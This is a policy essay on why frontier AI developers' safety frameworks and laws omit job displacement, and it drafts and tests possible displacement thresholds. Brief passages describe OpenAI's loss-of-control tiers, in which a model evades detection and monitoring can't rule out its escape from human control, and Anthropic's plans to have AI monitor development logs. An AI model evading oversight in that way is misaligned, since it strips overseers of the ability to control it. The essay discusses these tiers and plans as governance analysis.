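But cyberattacks and chemical weapons are not new either. OpenAI tracks them because AI could make them easier, cheaper or more common, and it defines the High level as an increase in an existing danger. Whether replacing workers with AI counts as new therefore depends on how the outcome is described. In 2021 a company could already replace some of its clerks with software, but employers in dozens of professions could not replace much of their staff within a few years at a small fraction of the cost.

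Recessions have destroyed millions of jobs quickly without AI. They do this mainly by reducing the work employers need done, and many of the jobs return when demand recovers. If AI takes over the work itself, the jobs may not return with demand. Fast displacement across many occupations at once therefore probably meets the "net new" criterion, while the slower replacement of a single occupation probably doesn't.

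### Instantaneous or irremediable

The last criterion requires that people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm be "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". An engineered pandemic could meet both conditions. The job displacement that may have begun so far seems to meet neither. The gap in young people's employment took more than three years to reach 19%.

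Governments also have ways to compensate workers. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the cost of insuring workers against AI disruption. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption "exceeds defined thresholds". These thresholds would measure harm that had already happened, and governments, not OpenAI, would have to act when they were crossed. But OpenAI presumably thinks a remedy is feasible, since it proposed one.

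How feasible it is to help displaced workers depends on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly. Replacing half of average compensation for two million people costs about $100 billion a year. For 16 million people, or a tenth of employees, it costs $800 billion, which would make it one of the largest federal programs. Help may also come late or miss people who need it, such as graduates who were never hired. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying policies, which implies that important ones are not yet in place. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its proposals as early and exploratory.

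Money also replaces only part of what a job provides, so compensation can limit the damage of losing one but not undo it. A translator who spent 25 years building skill and a reputation may never regain either in another occupation, even with a full year's pay and free retraining. A graduate who misses the usual first job may also miss the experience she would have needed for the second.

Bargaining power may be even harder to restore. Employees can ask for better pay partly because firms would struggle without them, and voters who work can ask for protection partly because the economy depends on their labor. If AI could do most of that work, both kinds of leverage would weaken. Displaced workers would then need help from governments and business owners who no longer depended on them, which would make compensation less certain. This argument is about a possible future and can't be tested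 with the employment data so far.

It has some support in OpenAI's stated aims. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control. People arguably lose some of that control when nobody needs their labor.

OpenAI has also applied this criterion flexibly before. It moved self-improvement into the Tracked Categories because the risk was "potentially irremediable", a looser standard than the inevitable harm the criterion describes. Rapid automation of whole jobs across the economy might meet that looser standard, but gradual losses that leave time for compensation and retraining would not.

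### Stated and inferred reasons

Neither OpenAI's chapters on categories and thresholds nor the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains why labor displacement is missing, so any account of the company's reasons is inference.

The closest OpenAI comes to explaining why the framework leaves out jobs is its reasoning about persuasion, a category in the first version. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company could say the same of jobs, and it organizes its policy work as if it believes this. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts "Workforce and economic transition" under resilience, alongside education, and frontier models under safety. Its 20 policy ideas are similarly divided between sharing prosperity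 and managing frontier risks.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that society needs to respond, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's treatment of biological risks supports his view. If a model reached the Critical biological level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and would also contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. The framework includes biological risks even though they also require a response from society, so that requirement alone isn't enough reason to leave out displacement.

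A better reason may be that OpenAI's usual safeguards don't suit job displacement. They include training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, and limiting access to people the company trusts. A model that refuses to help with pathogens can remain useful to nearly all its customers, but one that refused every task an employer might otherwise pay a person to do would have few customers left. OpenAI writes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, but with displacement the harm comes from the same capability that customers pay for. The company also has a commercial interest in avoiding a threshold that would restrict its products just as they became most valuable.

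OpenAI could still make displacement a Research Category. The only requirements are that a capability could cause or contribute to severe harm and that OpenAI is working to prepare for it. With GDPval and Richmond's report, the company has already done some of the work it promises for such categories. The main change would be that its internal safety group would periodically receive the results and have to consider whether the company should change its practices.

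## Economic harm in other developers' frameworks and in law

OpenAI is typical in leaving jobs out of its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the risks that twelve developers' frameworks covered as of December 2025, and none of the lists includes job displacement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks without adding it. Several developers have a threshold for automating one occupation, AI research, and Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold.

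### What the frameworks cover

The table compares six developers. The first three rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the other three come from METR's overview.

| Developer | Version | Risks covered | Is automating AI research a listed risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Yes |
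| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes |
| Meta | 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | No |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | As part of advanced autonomy |
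| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | No |

Developers do consider economic damage, but as a measure of how bad some other event would be. The Frontier Model Forum names it alongside deaths as a possible unit for limits on risk, and describes the frameworks as a way to manage threats to national security and public safety. The frameworks would therefore cover a cyberattack that shut down the banks, but not cheap automated bookkeeping, even if as many people lost their pay.

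Anthropic comes closest to giving a reason for leaving jobs out. It wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition doesn't require deaths or a specific dollar amount of damage. Job losses could plausibly meet it if they raised unemployment to 25% in several large economies, but not if they were limited to a few hundred thousand junior office jobs.

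Anthropic could also address displacement without writing a new threshold, by adding it to its next Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and in them it must explain how it chose the catastrophic risks to assess and why the benefits of its models justify those risks. If it counts productivity gains from automated office work among the benefits, it would make sense to count the lost wages too.

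Two of the twelve frameworks come closer to covering everyday social harm. Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, which could include a hiring tool that rejects people because of their race. Such harm builds up over many ordinary decisions, as harm from job displacement would. But METR does not count either company among the nine with capability thresholds, so their frameworks are weak precedents for a threshold on jobs.

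Google DeepMind provides a better precedent. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Like economic disruption, manipulation causes harm through many people's separate choices, but it involves a user who means to do harm, whereas an employer cutting staff usually doesn't.

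Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also had lower thresholds in some domains, called tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these are for risks that have become significant but are not yet critical, and reaching one triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards. A developer unwilling to hold back a model because of its effect on jobs might accept a threshold that only required it to investigate.

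Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes instead of model abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer using this approach describes an outcome it considers intolerable and scenarios in which a model helps cause it, then tests whether the model could uniquely enable those scenarios. A steep fall in employment could be one such outcome. It would be hard to show that one model uniquely enables it, though, because an employer who can't use one company's model can often buy another that is nearly as good.

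### Replacing AI researchers

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It worried that AI able to speed up AI development would bring new dangers faster than the company could assess them. It also thought this ability might be an early warning that AI would soon automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the lower for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work and the higher for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

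The lower level was probably the closest any developer has come to a displacement threshold, since it was defined by whether a model could do a junior employee's whole job. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it completely rewrote the policy, and the current version no longer contains the entry-level test.

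Under the current wording, the threshold is met in either of two cases:

- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever have over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

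Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic notes that this differs from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

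An employer deciding whether to replace staff would use a different threshold. Few firms would pay five times an accountant's salary for software that does the same work, but an AI developer might pay that much for research if it came much faster. The substitution test also applies to the whole research staff at once, so it would not be met if AI did 80% of the research, whether Anthropic then needed far fewer researchers or wanted many more. The test would therefore give very late warning of any threat to researchers' own jobs.

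Anthropic designed it for a different purpose. The policy is about automated research in fields "where fast progress could cause threats to international security" or upset the global balance of power. Its examples are AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, partly because models are probably best at it and partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other threats.

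Anthropic's plans for a company that has met the threshold cover security and control, but not what happens to the researchers. Anthropic will research how to defend its models against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior, and examine its models for dangerous tendencies.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers, so the expected doubling was presumably the deciding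 factor.

Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold was already a close call in the summer. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

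This experience is discouraging for anyone who wants to set a similar threshold for accountants or paralegals. Anthropic was assessing only its own workplace, with access to all the records, and developers know far less about other companies' workplaces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Yet the company revised the threshold's wording three times in 2026 and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also told investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward, and that this had happened before.

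In a July revision, Anthropic decided that AI speeding up research wouldn't count if other sources of progress slowed down and the overall pace stayed the same, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. By the same logic, a jobs threshold based on total employment would not capture work lost to AI as long as hiring elsewhere made up for it.

Other developers are also more concerned about runaway progress than about employment. Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research apply to models that could accelerate that research "to potentially destabilizing levels". Magic, which develops coding models, lists autonomous replication as a threat. METR defines this as an AI's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn enough revenue to keep running. Such an AI might well compete with people for paid work, but Magic lists the ability for other reasons.

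OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal compliance, contains the broadest test of working ability. Its tiers for loss of control cover both how well a model works and how well it deceives. At Tier 2, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it has escaped human control.

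A Tier 3 model could presumably do much of the world's office work. OpenAI would not treat that ability alone as a danger, because both tiers also require the ability to evade detection. It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But to apply these tiers, OpenAI would have to find out whether a model can carry out experts' projects across many fields, and a displacement threshold would need much the same evidence.

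### California's single incident

The *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the requirements of two laws. One is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's restatement of the definition, catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

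Displacement could easily cause $1 billion in losses, which is far below OpenAI's own standard for severe economic damage and equals a year's compensation for only about 10,000 average US employees. It is excluded because the harm must come from a single incident. If a thousand companies each replace ten workers over two years and none of those workers finds another job for a year, the workers lose $1 billion in total, but no single event caused the loss.

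A harder case would be a company that deploys a model in its call centers and dismisses 10,000 people the same day, which looks much more like a single incident. A regulator would still have to treat future wages as property damage or losses, which seems a strained reading, and show that the model, rather than a fall in business, caused the dismissals. Even then, the law would cover one employer's unusually abrupt layoffs but miss the gradual hiring slowdown that has worried economists so far.

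California's definition can't explain why developers originally left jobs out of their frameworks, because they began publishing them in September 2023, two years before the law. When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, it already found thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The legislature probably took its idea of catastrophe from the same circle of experts and companies.

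The law also allows developers to do more than it requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may use other definitions of catastrophic risk and goes beyond legal requirements in places. Anthropic likewise keeps its own broader definition and addresses California's definition in separate compliance documents. Either company could add a jobs threshold to its voluntary framework. But the legal duty to comply with a published framework probably wouldn't cover that threshold, so the company could later drop it as easily as OpenAI stopped publishing GDPval scores.

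New legislation might not change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that lawmakers require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. He also wants lawmakers to control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself. None of his five principles concerns employment, despite his prediction about entry-level office jobs. Slower progress would give workers and schools more time to adjust, but only as a side effect, and employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

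### The European definition

European law leaves more room to cover harm to jobs. The EU's AI Act defines the systemic risks of advanced models partly by their foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble also mentions economic security. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also consider whether there are others. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes harm to society at large and leaves space for other risks the developer identifies.

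The phrase "society as a whole" is a better argument for including jobs than the reference to economic security. Unemployment high enough to drain tax revenue and pension funds would affect nearly everyone, while "economic security" in EU policy usually refers to supply chains, critical infrastructure and dependence on hostile countries.

However, the act also requires that a systemic risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If an employer could cut the same staff using a cheaper model from two years ago, the newest models aren't the source of the risk. This argument is weaker for jobs that only the newest models can do from start to finish. A developer could therefore reasonably classify the sudden automation of whole occupations as a systemic risk, but not the gradual spread of AI assistants.

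For every systemic risk that a signatory identifies, the Code requires it to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. A developer that identified economic harm as a systemic risk would therefore have to specify a level of ability at paid work beyond its model's current level, and have some way to test for it. GDPval is too close to saturation for this, but scores on the Remote Labor Index still have room to rise.

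No developer appears to have classified displacement this way. OpenAI says it identifies systemic risks through its own research and, where appropriate, guidance from academics, industry bodies and governments. It currently identifies only the four risks that the Code names.

Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks, shows that a legal category can achieve little by itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, apparently because the Code requires it. OpenAI gives no capability levels for this risk, calls its approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before. If European regulators added job displacement as a fifth named risk, OpenAI could respond in much the same way. It would have a stronger case for doing so, because a test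 before release can't measure how many employers will use the model to replace people.

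## A job-displacement threshold, drafted and tested

No developer appears to have written a capability threshold for labor displacement. The draft below is only an illustration, but it is specific enough to check when it would have taken effect and what was happening to jobs at the time.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Measure | The win-or-tie rate on GDPval's 44 occupations, using 100 new private tasks per occupation each year |
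| Level | 50%, the point at which experts rate the model's work at least as good as a professional's on half of the tasks |
| Who measures | An evaluator that the US Department of Labor chooses and developers pay. It publishes every result, even after scores stop rising |
| Response | Within 30 days, the developer notifies the department and the public and names the highest-scoring occupations. It then supplies monthly counts of automating and augmenting use for those occupations' tasks. It may release the model on schedule |
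| Expiry | The duties lapse after two years unless employment in the named occupations has fallen behind a forecast that the department published at the start |

The response is much milder than holding back a model, but it still fits the usual meaning of a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as points at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. An outside evaluator runs the test because OpenAI stopped reporting official GDPval scores. The tasks are private because leading models did much worse on Mercor's held-out tasks than on the public ones.

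With 100 tasks per occupation, each occupation's score would have a margin of error of about 10 points, precise enough to tell the highest-scoring occupations from the lowest. The test would be affordable, costing about $3 million a year plus $2.4 million per model if experts charge $100 an hour. These estimates use the times measured in the GDPval paper, at which professionals would need about 30,000 hours a year to complete the 4,400 tasks, and three judges per task would need about 24,000 hours for each model.

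Two other versions keep the response but change the measure and the level. In the usage version, the duties begin when any occupation's observed exposure reaches 50%. In the outcome version, they begin when national unemployment reaches 5%.

### The benchmark version

In September 2025 the best model was 2.4 points short of parity on GDPval, and in December GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74%, so the benchmark version would have taken effect around the turn of 2026. Economy-wide displacement did not follow. Unemployment stood at 4.3% in early June, according to Fortune (2026), and at 4% in November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he didn't see a significant impact of AI on the US labor market.

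GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026, so raising the level from 50% to 80% would have delayed the notice by only a few months. A level of 90% would never have triggered the notice, because OpenAI stopped reporting scores before reporting one that high.

Parity also has a smaller economic effect than it seems to. At the GDPval paper's measured times, a model that succeeds half the time saves about 23% of the hours, after counting the time someone spends reviewing its work and redoing the failures. If such tasks fill half of a job, each unit of output needs about 12% less labor, and employment falls by about 6% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. A decline of that size is a reason to watch an occupation, but not to expect mass layoffs.

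The choice of benchmark matters far more than the threshold level. The highest published score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, so a threshold at parity on that benchmark would be far from being met.

It is too early, however, to call the GDPval notice a false alarm. Goldman Sachs' economists expect AI to have its larger effect on jobs in the years after 2027, and the draft's duties would lapse around the turn of 2028, just as that effect would be starting. A longer period would solve this problem, but a warning that has ten years to come true is hard to prove wrong, and officials could easily put off acting on it.

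### The usage version

Massenkoff and McCrory put computer programmers' observed exposure at about 75%, so the usage version would have taken effect in March 2026, when they published the scores. It would have applied to a specific occupation whose younger members were already struggling. But programmers belong to a broader group, computer and mathematical occupations, which scored 33%. A threshold that used broad groups would not have taken effect.

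Usage data should in principle give a better warning than capability measures, because they show that adoption has begun. But the warning is useful only if the data reach the government before employers act on what they have learned from using AI. Massenkoff and McCrory published their scores four to seven months after the Claude conversations behind them, and an employer can decide much faster to leave a vacancy unfilled. Monthly counts would shorten the delay.

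A threshold would also give developers a reason to classify use in ways that lower their scores. Suppose that automating use covers 30% of an occupation's time and augmenting use covers 40%. Augmenting use counts half, so the score is 50% and the duties begin. If the developer reclassifies a sixth of the automating use as augmenting, the score falls to 47.5% and the duties don't begin. The developer could do this without falsifying anything, because feedback loops, in which a user asks for repeated changes, could reasonably go in either group. They made up about a third of the interactions that Jadhav and Danve analyzed. The draft would therefore need an outside body to set the categories as well as run the tests.

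### The outcome version

The 5% level comes from Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework*, which recommends unemployment as the "primary trigger" for government responses to AI disruption because people understand it and statistical agencies measure it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The framework has three tiers, at about 5%, at about 10%, and above historical peaks. The third tier could mean about 15% if measured since the Second World War, or about 25% if the Great Depression is included.

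With unemployment at 4%, the outcome version has not taken effect. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so the number of unemployed would have to rise by 1.7 million from today's level to trigger the outcome version, and by about 10 million to trigger its 10% tier. Those workers, at least, would be warned too late.

The unemployment rate alone also can't show whether AI is the cause. The US rate has averaged more than 5% since 1948 and reached 10% in 2009, long before generative AI. If 5% unemployment triggered duties for developers, they would face those duties in many ordinary downturns. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by assigning to its lowest tier measures that it thinks make sense in almost any economy, such as training grants and easier occupational licensing.

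A national unemployment rate can also miss displacement. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and others keep their jobs at lower pay. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income too.

A narrower outcome would have triggered the duties much sooner. For example, they could have begun when employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell 10% behind that of their less exposed peers. In ADP's payroll records, that gap had reached 15% by July 2025, before OpenAI released GDPval.

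| Version | When it would have taken effect | What had happened to jobs by then |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval at 50% | Around the turn of 2026 | No economy-wide displacement; young workers in exposed jobs already well behind |
| Observed exposure at 50% in any occupation | March 2026 | Much the same |
| Unemployment at 5% | Not yet | Would require about 1.7 million more unemployed |
| Young workers in exposed jobs 10% behind | By July 2025 | The gap had already reached 15% |

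The youth measure would have taken effect earliest, but it could serve as a warning only for older workers, and there is little sign so far that the decline among young workers is spreading to them. Economists still disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

### Safety nets that start automatically

An outcome trigger is better suited to paying benefits than to warning of job losses. Benefits go to people who have already lost income, so it matters less if the trigger is late. The cause of the job losses also matters less, because a laid-off accountant needs money whether she lost her job to AI or to a recession.

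The United States already has a program of this kind, Extended Benefits, created in 1970, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. It suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

A trigger that compares unemployment with its recent average could miss a slow loss of jobs to AI entirely. Suppose extra benefits begin only when unemployment is 20% above its average for the previous two years. If unemployment rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, it goes from 4% to 8% in a decade without ever meeting that condition. In the third year, for example, it is 5.2%, only 13% above the previous two-year average of 4.6%. The rule catches recessions, but it also needs a fixed unemployment level to catch gradual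 displacement.

OpenAI has also proposed aid that expands once AI disruption passes "defined thresholds", but its summary doesn't specify the levels or who would measure them. OpenAI also recommends that governments first make existing programs work at scale, which is sensible because a well-timed trigger is little use if the money arrives late. According to Anthropic, many US states took months to set up emergency extensions during the pandemic.

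Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to the part of OpenAI's plan that ties aid to "industry-specific displacement". It compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program whose strict eligibility rules excluded many workers who had lost jobs to imports. AI would probably make such rules harder to apply. If salespeople start doing their own data analysis with ChatGPT, the analyst their company no longer hires may not work in an industry that looks disrupted.

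Governments would also have to judge whether the lost jobs will come back, which an unemployment rate of 10% doesn't show. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, displacement by AI would look at first like an ordinary downturn. Anthropic warns that some policies suited to a temporary shock could worsen a lasting fall in demand for labor by tying income more closely to employment when people may need income without a job.

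### A version in two steps

These results suggest splitting the threshold in two. Occupations would go on a watch list based on a capability score, and aid would expand if employment in them then fell. The government might expand aid if young workers' employment in a listed occupation stayed more than 5% below forecast for two quarters in a row.

The payroll data show that the choice of forecast could decide whether aid expands. Suppose the Labor Department had put the most exposed fifth of occupations on its list in November 2022. If it had expected young workers there to keep pace with those in the least exposed fifth, they would have fallen about 18 points short by June 2026, and aid would have expanded long before then. If it had instead extended the trend since mid-2020, it would have forecast a fall of about 19 points, slightly more than the actual one, and aid would never have expanded.

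Either forecast would have been defensible in 2022, so the department would have to choose one before it knew the results, as the draft requires. It would still face pressure to pick the one that suited its budget. The extra step's one clear advantage is that a wrong capability score would lead only to closer monitoring, so officials could set the capability threshold low without committing the government to any spending.

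### OpenAI's definition of AGI as an economic threshold

OpenAI once had a threshold for paid work with contractual consequences. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term through OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest partner, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

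The charter doesn't specify a test or define "most" work. Suppose desk jobs account for 45% of employment and 60% of wages. An AI that outperformed people at all of them would meet the definition by wages but not by number of jobs.

A contract needs a more exact definition. Willison cites a December 2024 report in The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor guide to job displacement. The sum is about 0.6% of what US employers spend on pay and benefits a year, and OpenAI could earn it from products that replaced no workers.

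In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI. They dropped the threshold the following April. Under the new terms, announced on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

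Four months later, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The next month, Epoch AI tested Astra on tasks from its own staff's jobs and found that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

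This history should worry anyone drafting a displacement threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, yet they tried a financial test, then an expert panel, and finally chose a contract that didn't depend on AGI at all. OpenAI also became readier to announce AGI once it had nothing to lose by doing so, although by then it had a better model too. A threshold for notifying governments would have lower stakes than Microsoft's license, which might make it easier to keep. The parties would still need to agree on a test before any model came close to passing it.

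### Whether capability could outrun adjustment

A threshold is needed mainly because AI might improve faster than workers and institutions can adapt. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) describes Anthropic's economic scenarios, which cover a wide range of outcomes. In the modest scenario, the US economy is less than 2% larger by January 2030 than it would be without AI. In the extreme one, it is about a third larger, having grown by more than 9% a year. A student who began a four-year degree in 2026 would have little chance to change course before graduating into whichever economy had emerged.

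Anthropic's policy framework goes further than asking for notice, saying the company would support government rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, at around 10% unemployment. It cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the idea that governments should steer or stage the rollout of a highly disruptive technology when they can't fully compensate the losers. But many firms would already have reorganized by the time unemployment reached 10%, so governments would need to prepare these rules well in advance.

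Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI's spread through safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation.

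The record since 2025 mostly supports the view that organizations are the bottleneck in job displacement. The best GDPval score rose from 48% to 85% in seven months while the unemployment rate barely moved. If that view is right, a capability threshold measures the wrong thing, and a government would learn more from surveys of how firms use AI.

Hiring may be an exception, because an employer can stop recruiting before it changes anything else. A manager who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year can leave the post empty now, without buying any software. Most office work also lacks the safety rules that slow adoption in medicine or aviation. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore more reassuring about people who already have jobs than about those looking for their first.

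Their view is also compatible with a duty to give notice. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A notice wouldn't stop anyone from using AI, and their own plans include regular tests meant to give early warning of what AI could do.

### What developers know first, and what notice is worth

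Developers test models before releasing them, but the early warning this provides is of limited use for job displacement. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after its August warning about the model's cyber capabilities. Four weeks matter a great deal to a bank that has to fix its software, but little to a government whose training programs take years.

Usage logs are a more lasting advantage, because outsiders can't reproduce them. Anthropic supports legally requiring AI developers, itself included, to report how customers use their models and how the workforce is affected. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and flag early signals. Such a unit could use the monthly counts in the draft even if the benchmark that triggered them turned out to be a poor indicator.

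Access to the data doesn't make a developer a good forecaster. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* describes how Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs upset the Trump administration in 2025. A year later, his own head of economics still saw no significant effect. Both could still be right, since Amodei allowed five years for his prediction to come true. A published measure with a fixed threshold would at least let outsiders check such warnings and make them depend less on how alarmed a chief executive is.

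Advance notice is most useful for help that takes a long time to build up. Anthropic wants the government to expand investment accounts to young adults and exposed workers while unemployment is still near 5%, because the accounts need time to grow. An account that starts with $5,000 and earns 5% a year holds about $5,500 after two years and $8,100 after ten. For someone who loses a job in the second year, the account is worth little more than a one-off payment. Anthropic partly concedes this when it says such accounts can't compensate for permanent job losses that come soon.

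Some of the damage may also last. AI Frontiers points to wage scarring, in which a period of unemployment lowers a person's earnings long afterward. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs, can soften this. According to the same article, one US program increased participants' chance of employment by an estimated 8 to 17% and largely paid for itself, but Anthropic notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. If prevention works better than compensation, even an unreliable early warning has some value, as long as acting on it costs little.

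### Ordinary use and willing rivals

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can't work against job displacement as it does against biological weapons, because displacement comes from requests that customers pay for. A small shop that could never afford a lawyer and a company that has just dismissed its paralegal might both ask a model to draft the same lease. If the model refuses, it protects the paralegal's job but leaves the shop without help. Kapoor and colleagues count bans on AI legal advice among the rules that hinder progress.

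This is a convincing argument against blocking capabilities, but some ways of limiting the harm don't require changing the model. Anthropic suggests that companies adopting AI decide in advance how to use the time it frees, instead of cutting staff by default, and that governments offer tax credits to firms that move workers into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that these credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. These measures would keep most of AI's benefit while reducing the harm, as safety rules do for cars.

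Competition also makes it harder to hold back a model. Anthropic writes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others, and wants any rules on pace to apply to the whole industry. Suppose a developer with 30% of the market stops selling a model for accounting work, and 90% of its customers switch to a rival. Total use falls by only 3%, and the developer loses most of that business to the rival. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

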